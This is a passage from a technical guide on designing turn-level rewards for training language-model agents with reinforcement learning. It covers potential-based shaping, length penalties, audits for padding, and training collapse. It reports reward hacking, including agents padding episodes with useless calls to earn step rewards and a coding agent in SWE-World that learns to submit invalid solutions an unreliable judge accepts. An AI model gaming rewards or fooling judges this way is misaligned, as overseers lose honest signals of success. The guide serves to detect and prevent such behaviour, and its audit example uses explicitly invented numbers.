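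This is good evidence about the final agent but weaker evidence that the reward is safe. The baseline is the untrained model, which got stuck in a loop on 14% of tasks, versus 5% after training. Removing those loops shortens episodes and could hide some extra successful calls. An agent trained on the outcome reward alone would be a more informative baseline. Training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have made it harder for the agent to discover a loop that earns extra reward.

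A designer could cut the bonus to 0.005, which is below the threshold for an agent that is sure to succeed. The smaller bonus wouldn't weaken the training signal when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO divides by the spread of returns. Returns of 0.015, −0.005, 0.010 and 0.005 produce the same update as returns of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10.

But because of this rescaling, a smaller bonus gives no protection in those groups. Only the bonus distinguishes the attempts, so training favors the attempt with the most successful calls, however small the bonus per call. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wang that agents trained with GRPO collapse when the only thing distinguishing attempts is a bonus that doesn't match the task. The bonus therefore has to measure something the designer wants.

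### Reward progress towards a known answer

A tool call can succeed without being useful. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was close to the right answer to a question about a wedding. It then searched a page for "Pippa Middleton" and found a sentence about a different wedding, which led it to a wrong answer. The reward in *SpeechGym* would give this call +0.1 because it succeeded, whereas the method proposed in *TRACE* gave it −3.63.

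TRACE uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate how close the agent is to the answer:

1. After each call, the frozen model calculates the average log-probability, per token, of the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far.
2. Reversing the sign and adding a small constant gives a gap, d, which is large when the correct answer looks unlikely.
3. The potential is Φ = log(d₀/d), where d₀ is the gap before the first call.
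4. The credit for a call is the change in Φ, which equals log(gap before/gap after).

Halving the gap earns log 2 ≈ 0.69, a call that adds nothing earns zero, and a misleading call earns negative credit. An episode's credits add up to log(d₀/d_T), where d_T is the final gap, so redundant calls can't increase the total. In one episode, the agent earned 5.86 for opening a report that named the venue of a boxing match, then 0.00 for searching the report again to confirm the name.

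TRACE replaces each call's credit with a weighted average of that credit and the credits of the next two calls, so that a search can share the credit when it only lists the page that a later call opens. The weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, each divided by their sum, 2.44. The last three calls also get an extra share of the credit for the outcome.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the total no longer depends only on the endpoints. Suppose one call makes progress worth 1 and the others make none. If the useful call comes in the middle of a long episode, it gets 0.41, the call before it gets 0.33 and the one before that gets 0.26, so the total is 1. If the useful call comes first, no earlier calls share the credit, and the total is 0.41. If it comes last, the total is about 1.71 because the averages near the end cover fewer calls. The total therefore depends on when progress happens, and a call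 that makes no progress gets positive credit if it comes just before one that does.

Still, this is unlikely to cause much padding. Credit for progress reaches back only two calls, so a long run of useless searches earns almost nothing. TRACE also trains each call on its own averaged credit and the outcome, without adding up the progress credits of all later calls. In the example, making the decisive call immediately earns more (0.41) than making a useless call first (0.33).

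Tao and colleagues trained agents to answer hard research questions using up to 60 tool calls. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

TRACE also beat GRPO on the three other benchmarks with both models. The main weakness is that the comparisons mostly use single training runs. On the larger model, GSPO, another outcome-only method, reached 39.7%, so TRACE's lead over GSPO was half its lead over GRPO.

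The experiments provide stronger evidence for rewarding progress than for telescoping. A version that divides each change in log-probability by the remaining gap doesn't telescope, yet it scored 34.6%, compared with 35.5% for the version that does. The number of later calls in the average mattered more. With the longest average that Tao and colleagues tried, accuracy fell to 28.9%, slightly below the accuracy with the outcome reward alone.

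Episodes also lengthened earlier in training with TRACE than with GRPO. Tao and colleagues interpret this as useful exploration, which is plausible because the questions require several documents and accuracy rose too. But we can't tell from episode length alone whether calls were useful or redundant.

The method needs a short, known answer. A correct software patch might be hundreds of lines long, and many patches could be correct, so the probability of one reference patch may be a poor measure of progress.

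### Keep some credit for unfinished work

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the outcome reward then provides no signal. With eight attempts, this happens in 66% of groups at a success rate of 5% and in 92% at a success rate of 1%.

Hu and colleagues therefore let the agent keep part of its final potential, which standard shaping would take back. They generate long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database, from a hidden correct solution. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with that solution and calculates a potential between 0 and 1. Each stage counts only as much as the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong table earns nothing. The total reward is

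(1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + λ × final Φ

with λ = 0.25. The agent receives the second term as a series of changes in Φ, so destroying finished work costs it reward.

To test this, they ran 24 groups of eight attempts at the retail task. All 192 attempts got an outcome reward of 0, but the final potential varied within every group. One agent built the complete database but ran out of room before submitting it, so it got the same outcome reward as an agent that did nothing would.

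Keeping the final potential changes the objective, as Hu and colleagues say. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one earns at most 0.25, so a success always earns more than a failure. But a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. For example, a policy that never passes but has an average final potential of 0.9 earns 0.225 on average. A policy that passes 15% of the time, and whose failures have a final potential of only 0.1, earns about 0.209, so training favors the policy that never passes.

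They prove a limit on how bad this can get. If the two policies pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the reward can favor the less successful policy, p₁, only if

p₂ − p₁ < (1 − p₁) × λ/(1 + λ)

The difference in success rates must be less than 20 percentage points with λ = 0.25 and less than 5 with λ = 0.05. If training divides by the spread of rewards, λ cancels in groups where every attempt fails, so a designer can often use the smaller value.

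Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use a similar reward, mainly for mathematics. They list the intermediate results in one reference solution to each problem. The potential is the number of these results that the agent has reached, and each segment of its reasoning is rewarded by how much it increases the potential. A correct final answer counts as reaching all of them, so an agent loses no reward by finding a shorter route.

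Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same best policies as an outcome reward if some policy is certain to succeed, but many hard tasks have no such policy. Suppose there are ten results, including the final answer. An agent that always reaches the other nine but never answers correctly earns 0.9 of the maximum reward, more than the 0.8 earned by an agent that solves the problem 80% of the time and otherwise reaches no results. Hu and colleagues' argument limits the possible loss in success rate to 90 percentage points here, compared with 20 for their own reward. A designer can lower this limit by adding a separate reward for the correct answer.

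*TEV* also provides some direct evidence about episode length. Hu and colleagues compared their reward with one that gave the current potential on every turn, much like the running total that *ViStep-RL* tested. With the running total, attempts were longer and the agent more often ran out of context before submitting. The arithmetic predicts this, but the running-total version also gave each turn no credit for later rewards, so the form of the reward was not the only difference between the two designs.

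The effect on success is less clear. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the average score on 18 held-out tasks was 25% both before training and after training on the outcome reward alone, and 29% after training with either the running total or the changes in potential. The agent rewarded for changes fully solved two tasks in at least one of five attempts, while the others each solved one. The reduction in computing time was larger. Each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with changes in potential and 16.7 with the outcome reward, which wasted many more groups.

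An agent that receives partial credit can also still learn to stop too early. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with a limit of 4,000 tokens and one with 8,000, on problems that the model had never solved in 16 attempts. When both were tested with 16,000 tokens, the 4,000-token version did better, because the 8,000-token version had learned to guess an answer and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that 8,000 tokens was just enough for an occasional success, which encouraged the model to rush. With 4,000 tokens it never succeeded, so all its reward came from intermediate results.

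### Learn step rewards by comparing attempts

Some tasks have no reference solution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, propose a method called iStar that needs only a judgement of which complete attempts were better. They train a second model to prefer the better attempts, and give each action the reward

r = β log(q/p)

Here p is the probability the agent's current policy assigned to the action, q is the probability the second model assigns to it, and β is 0.05. The reward is positive if the comparisons made the action look better and negative if they made it look worse.

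Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The actions' rewards are then about 0.024 and −0.046, which average −0.011 under the current policy. This average can never be above zero, whatever the second model has learned, because it equals −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

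A typical extra step therefore doesn't increase the sum of these rewards. But the sum doesn't telescope, and an agent that always chose the better action would earn 0.024 each time. If it could return to the same situation, it could increase its total reward by looping. Retraining the second model makes such a loop harder to exploit, because the reward for an action shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to choose it.

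The comparisons also help to set the zero point, since complete attempts can differ in length. The formula already rules out a constant offset because each model's probabilities must add up to 1.

The way Liu and colleagues then turn step rewards into credit matters more for episode length. They subtract the average of all the step rewards in the group from each step reward, divide by the spread of those rewards, and add the result to the credit for the outcome. A step with an average reward gets zero step credit, even if that reward was negative. However, each step gets step credit only for its own reward, so an agent gets no direct credit for continuing in order to collect more step rewards later.

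Adding iStar's step rewards to the training method raised the average success rate over three runs from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a box-pushing puzzle. Episodes became shorter during training on both tasks.

In a single-run test on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating credit gave a success rate of 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for the full method. This suggests that designers should keep learned step rewards out of that sum, although the test doesn't show whether episode length caused the difference.

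Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on conversations in which the agent pursued a social goal and GPT-4o scored the result from 0 to 10. They describe the largest gains as 14% and 48%, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 2% and 7%.

### Charge for length only when it has a cost

Extra turns may cost money or keep a customer waiting. A designer can penalize them in the reward, but the form of the penalty determines which attempts become shorter.

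The Huawei Cloud team that wrote *SearchArt* (2026) found that its search agent often searched too much. Many attempts exceeded the model's context limit because the agent repeated unproductive searches, and tool failures weren't the main cause. The team added a penalty for redundant calls, along with a turn reward that depends on x, the fraction of the allowed turns that the agent used. This reward is low for very short attempts, rises with length, and falls again for very long ones. Below a first threshold, τ₁, it equals

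−1 + (x/τ₁)²

The agent gets this reward once per attempt, so the reward can't build up over many turns. But where it rises with the number of turns, it encourages longer attempts. Suppose the limit is 100 turns and τ₁ is 0.1. An agent that answers after four turns gets −0.84, and one that answers after eight gets −0.36. If the agent already knows the answer after four turns, it can increase its reward by making four useless searches before answering.

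This may do little harm in *SearchArt*, because the team removed questions that a baseline model could answer without searching. With a mixture of easy and hard questions, a designer could leave out the rising part, because the outcome reward already discourages an agent from answering early when the answer is likely to be wrong.

A fixed penalty on every turn can make it best for the agent to give up. Penalizing turns only in successful attempts avoids this. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.01 per turn, and a hard question takes 30 turns with a 20% chance of success. If every attempt is penalized, the expected return is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is worse than giving up immediately. If only successful attempts are penalized, it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14. The total penalty must stay below the reward for success, even at the time limit.

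Penalizing turns only in successful episodes can still make an agent less reliable. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in 10 turns, and another succeeds 85% of the time in 25 turns. If a success earns 1 minus the turn penalties and a failure earns 0, a penalty of 0.01 per turn gives the faster policy an average reward of 0.72 and the more reliable one 0.64. With a penalty of 0.002, the averages are 0.78 and 0.81. The designer should set the penalty by deciding how many extra turns to accept for one more percentage point of success.

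It also does nothing about failed attempts that keep repeating the same steps, which were a large part of the problem in *SearchArt*. Penalizing a repeated call that returns the same result targets these attempts more directly.

GRPO can make a small per-turn penalty much stronger than the designer intended. Suppose four attempts all succeed, in 10, 12, 14 and 20 turns. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, their credits are about 1.1, 0.5, 0 and −1.6, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.001 per turn. The longest attempt gets strongly negative credit even though it did what the user wanted. This may be a serious problem, since favoring shorter successes lowered the scores of larger models in the *ProCredit* experiments. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this amplification.

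### Check whether turn rewards are likely to help

Before adding turn rewards, a designer can run a group of several attempts at each training task and count the groups that contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 30%, about 94% of groups of eight would contain both, so the outcome reward already gives a signal for almost every group. At 5%, only about a third would contain both.

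Fu and colleagues tested how this changes with task length. They trained a small model on artificial mathematics problems, controlling the number of steps between the given facts and the answer. The table shows success rates after equal amounts of training.

| Steps needed | Untrained | Outcome only | Progress credited to the whole attempt | Progress credited to each segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
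| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 19.1% |

Giving credit for each segment worked slightly worse than the outcome reward on the shortest problems but much better on the longer ones. This fits the theory, since long problems produce few complete successes but many partial ones.

A dense reward can also be worse than none if it measures the wrong thing. In the same experiment, another version rewarded each segment for being logically consistent, but reasoning can be consistent without getting closer to the answer. Its success rate on the shortest problems was 32.9%, less than half that of the outcome reward.

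Fu and colleagues suggest checking a progress score before training. They give the agent the first part of a reference solution, let it continue many times, and record how often it succeeds, then repeat this with longer and longer parts. If the score measures progress, it should rise with the success rate. Their chosen scoring prompt had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rate, compared with 0.77 for a standard prompt.

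A designer should also try to cheat the score. Hu and colleagues required 14 kinds of fake work, such as empty files and copies of the input, to have a potential of zero in every task. For an agent with search tools, the designer can similarly insert repeated searches and check that the score doesn't rise.

### Choose a form of reward

The table assumes that γ = 1, that the agent can see how many turns remain, and that an agent that runs out of turns gets no success reward. "Theory" means what the reward favors, and "experiments" means results from trained agents. No experiment has compared all these rewards on the same task.

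| Can you check success? | Can you measure progress? | Does length have a real cost? | Suggested reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Outcome reward only | Theory and experiments, if some attempts succeed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Outcome reward, with a small charge on successes | Theory for the form of the charge; experiments with related rewards have mixed results |
| Yes | Yes | No | Outcome reward plus changes in progress. If most groups fail completely, let the agent keep a small part of the final potential | Theory for the effect on length and the limit on wrong preferences; experiments by Tao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues for success rates |
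| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, with a small charge on successes | Theory only for the combination |
| No | Yes | No | Changes in progress, keeping the final potential as the objective | Theory for the effect on length; the result depends on how well the score measures the goal |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same, with a charge per turn that adds up to less than the progress available on the longest task | Theory only |
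| No | No | No | Comparisons of complete attempts, with learned step rewards kept out of the total | Experiments by Liu and colleagues, with small gains on conversations |
| No | No | Yes | Comparisons of complete attempts by judges who count extra turns as a cost | Theory only |

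## Find out whether a training run is paying for length

Arithmetic can rule out many bad rewards, but it is harder to apply when a model produces the step scores or the training method rescales them. A designer can test such rewards on recorded episodes with little compute before training starts. During training, episodes that grow longer are only a warning sign, because several possible causes have nothing to do with the reward.

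### Insert useless steps into recorded episodes

The useless steps that help set the zero of a learned reward can also test a complete reward. You can insert one, with any results the tool would return, into each of a few hundred recorded episodes, including failed ones. You then score each episode again in full, because a scoring model that reads everything so far may also change its scores for later steps. With the new scores, you recalculate the return using the γ that training will use.

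If the return rises on average, the reward encourages that kind of step. In the running example, inserting a call just before a correct answer raises the return from that point by 0.1 with γ = 1 and by 0.05 with γ = 0.95. With an outcome reward alone and no discounting, the return should not change.

A reward can pass this test and still ruin training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents to predict what they would observe next. Each step earned 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so these rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode, while success at a household task earned 10. Eleven runs still collapsed, and in the household tasks the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but almost never succeeding.

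GRPO caused this by dividing by the spread of rewards, which magnified the prediction rewards when every attempt in a group failed. Cutting the 0.1 to 0.01 therefore didn't help. The software also calculated the average and spread over individual steps, so it made no difference that the rewards nearly cancelled over an episode. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

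The designer should therefore also run the original and padded episodes, grouped with other attempts at the same task, through the code that turns rewards into credit. This doesn't take much data. Ma and colleagues found a very large difference between credit recalculated with and without discounting, using 119 to 189 groups of successful attempts per model.

The main weakness of the insertion test is that it covers only the padding the designer thinks of. A trained agent may find useless steps that look much better, such as a reworded search that returns the same facts. A partial remedy is to have another language model write steps that look productive but add no information, and insert those too.

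### Score a policy that stalls

The next test compares three scripted policies on the same tasks. The first solves the task and submits promptly. The second solves it, makes useless calls until the last turn, and then submits. The third makes useless calls and never submits. The second and third need separate scores because a large reward for success can make never submitting score lower than prompt submission, even when delayed submission scores higher.

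Repeating the comparison at several time limits helps distinguish a recurring step reward from a one-off reward. If the stalling score rises by the same amount for each extra turn, the agent can collect a step reward indefinitely. With discounting, the rise should level off. A stalling score that is higher than the prompt score but doesn't grow with the time limit suggests a one-off reward, such as a bonus for using some minimum number of turns.

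This test shows which behavior the reward favors, but training may not produce that behavior. The customer-service agent in *SpeechGym* could have earned more reward by repeating successful calls, but it didn't learn to. A script that stalls in only one way can also miss a loop that earns more reward.

### Track length, reward and success together

The training chart should show average episode length, return and success rate together, with total step reward and outcome reward as separate curves. The success rate should come from a fixed set of held-out tasks and a check that isn't used in the step rewards. When a reward favors longer episodes, length and step reward typically rise while success stalls or falls.

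*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) compares three rewards for training a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using the same tasks and number of updates. The first run used only a score for the finished work. The second added a language model's score for each turn, with a constant weight. The third added the same turn scores but reduced their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. A different model judged the finished work wherever the task needed a judge.

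| Reward | Average turns | Tool calls | Attempts that ran out of budget | Score for finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 45 | 52 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Turn scores, constant weight | 82 | 166 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Turn scores, reduced to zero | 57 | 100 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With a constant weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. The runs differed in little else, which is good evidence that the turn scores caused the extra length. But the averages come from repeated tests of each trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

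The insertion and stalling tests would misdescribe this reward if applied to a sum of turn scores, because Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score only with those of other attempts at the same turn number. An agent therefore got no direct credit for collecting more scores later. Episodes may have run long because the scoring model rated another look at the footage above committing to an edit. Each look might seem reasonable by itself, even when the agent has already seen enough. The designer can test for this by giving the scoring model an episode that is ready to submit and comparing its scores for submitting and for inspecting the footage again.

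Longer episodes can also be better. The agent in the third row took 12 more turns than the one trained on the outcome alone and got the highest score. Almost all of its advantage came from the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions.

Comparing combined rewards across runs can also be misleading. *LongTraceRL* (2026) compares a reward that gives partial credit only to right answers with one that also gives it to wrong answers. The second had a higher combined reward by the end of training, even though its outcome reward and partial-credit score were lower. Its average test score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 for the first.

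Average length can mislead too. If many attempts hit the limit, the average understates how long they would have continued, so the chart should also show the share that hit the limit. The average can also rise because the mix of tasks has changed. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, drops tasks that every attempt solves. The remaining tasks may be harder and need more steps, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Measuring length on the held-out tasks avoids this problem.

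### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent answers questions about a company's documents. A model scores each tool call from 0 to 0.1, a correct answer earns 1, and there is no discounting.

Before training, the team inserts useless steps into 300 recorded episodes. Restating the plan adds nothing to the return, repeating a search adds 0.02, and reopening a document adds 0.04. The team then writes a script that makes five useful calls, worth 0.06 each, and submits the right answer on turn 6. Two stalling scripts make the same five calls and then keep reopening a document.

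| Time limit | Submits on turn 6 | Submits on the last turn | Never submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.30 | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1.30 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| 80 | 1.30 | 4.26 | 3.30 |

With a limit of 20 turns, never submitting earns less than a prompt answer, but with a limit of 40 it earns more. A team that tested only the never-submit script at 20 turns would have found nothing wrong. Submitting on the last turn earns more than a prompt answer at every limit, and each extra turn adds 0.04.

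Suppose the team trains the agent anyway, with a limit of 40.

| Update | Average turns | Return | Step rewards | Outcome reward | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 100 | 13 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 200 | 26 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 58% |

Until update 100, episode length and success rise together, so the extra turns may be useful. After that, length doubles and the return rises by 0.51, but the whole increase comes from step rewards.

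The team next looks at tasks that the agent solved at both update 100 and update 200. Successes that take 13 turns earn 1.66 at both updates, so the agent hasn't learned to choose calls that score higher. But the average success at update 200 takes 26 turns and earns 2.18. The 13 extra turns add 0.52, or 0.04 each, the same amount that reopening a document added in the insertion test.

This comparison can't show whether the extra turns helped the agent find the answer. To test this, the team replays the first 13 turns of the 26-turn successes and then makes the agent answer. The agent is right 95% of the time, so nearly all the later turns were padding. This check is most useful when the scoring model scores padding as useful work, because it doesn't depend on the step scores.

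Finally, the team restarts training twice from update 100. One run keeps the old reward, and the other subtracts 0.045 from the score of every call, so reopening a document scores -0.005 and a useful call still scores 0.015. If episodes grow only in the first run and success does not drop in the second, the old reward caused the longer episodes.

### Check whether the extra steps are useful

Agents can come to rely on long episodes even without step rewards. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, rewarding only the outcome, and tested them with different turn limits. The trained models did much better than the untrained ones when they had plenty of turns, but with tight limits their advantage shrank, and on some tasks they did worse.

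To see why, the researchers put both models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. The trained model's actions were better in only 47% of situations on a coding task and 43% on FrozenLake, a small grid game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. From those situations, the trained model solved the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, which takes extra turns.

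Lowering the turn limit to see whether success falls can mislead a designer about padding in two ways. An agent that can't see the limit may still be padding when it reaches it, so it fails as if it had needed more turns. An agent that can see the limit may pad until the last turn and then submit, so its results look fine at every limit. Requiring an answer partway through, as in the audit, avoids both problems for tasks where the agent can answer at any time. For tasks such as editing files, the designer can run the final check on the state after each turn to see when it first passes.

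### Check how the loss treats long answers

The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the training loss by the number of tokens in the response. As in PPO, this reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer and the reward on each token of a long right one.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and tested a correction, Dr. GRPO, on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as improvement in the reward slowed. With Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length, length grew less, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the spread of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor. Liu and colleagues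 found the same divisor in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this correction when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. A reward that increases with length produces the same symptom. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers on the same task helps distinguish the two causes. The length divisor should lengthen mainly the wrong answers, while a positive step reward lengthens the right ones as well.

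Later work supports the first half of this prediction. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks the gap between the two lengths during training and finds that wrong answers tended to be longer under GRPO with a small Qwen model. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. But wrong answers may be longer just because hard problems need more work, so a gap at one point in training is weak evidence. Repeating part of the run with only the divisor changed is a much better test.

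### Check what happens to cut-off answers

Training software often penalizes any answer that reaches the length limit. *DAPO* points out that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Excluding cut-off answers from the loss made training more stable and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Later, adding a graded penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. This penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

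These choices can change length even when the step rewards stay the same. If training ignores cut-off answers, nothing directly discourages the agent from running into the limit. A graded penalty discourages it, and could hide the effect of a reward that favors longer answers. So the designer should mark any change in how training treats cut-off answers on the length chart, and look separately at the answers that finished. If the length trend shifts right after such a change, the change is the more likely cause.

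*DAPO* also changes the length divisor, by averaging over all the tokens in a group instead of within each answer. It reports that averaging within each answer led to an unhealthy rise in length, partly because this penalized gibberish and repetition too little in very long answers. The change added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

### Recognize other kinds of collapse

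Agents can also collapse for reasons unrelated to length. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated shop, with at most five turns per episode. In several games, the models improved at first and then began to repeat the same phrases and choices, which the paper calls an "Echo Trap".

The warning signs of collapse were different from those of padding. The spread of rewards within groups often dropped first. On FrozenLake with PPO, it fell sharply at update 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until update 90. The randomness of the model's output sometimes became erratic, and after sudden jumps in the size of the updates, recovery was unlikely. Reasoning also got shorter, falling from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The spread of rewards also drops when an agent masters a task, so a drop alone doesn't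 prove collapse.

Checking whether the return rises or falls as episodes grow helps to separate these cases, because it rises when the reward favors length. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite in a model rewarded only for its final answer and formatting. Late in training, its responses suddenly became very long and its reward dropped sharply. The model then learned to answer without reasoning, so its output shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered. The long responses can't have been a way to collect more reward, since the reward fell while they lasted.

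Short episodes don't prove that a reward is sound either. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent trained with an unreliable judge learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the judge accepted, and its episodes shrank drastically after update 20. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, episodes shortened gradually while the reward rose steadily. Reward rose and episodes shortened in both runs, so only an independent check of the solutions could distinguish a more efficient agent from one that had learned to fool the judge.
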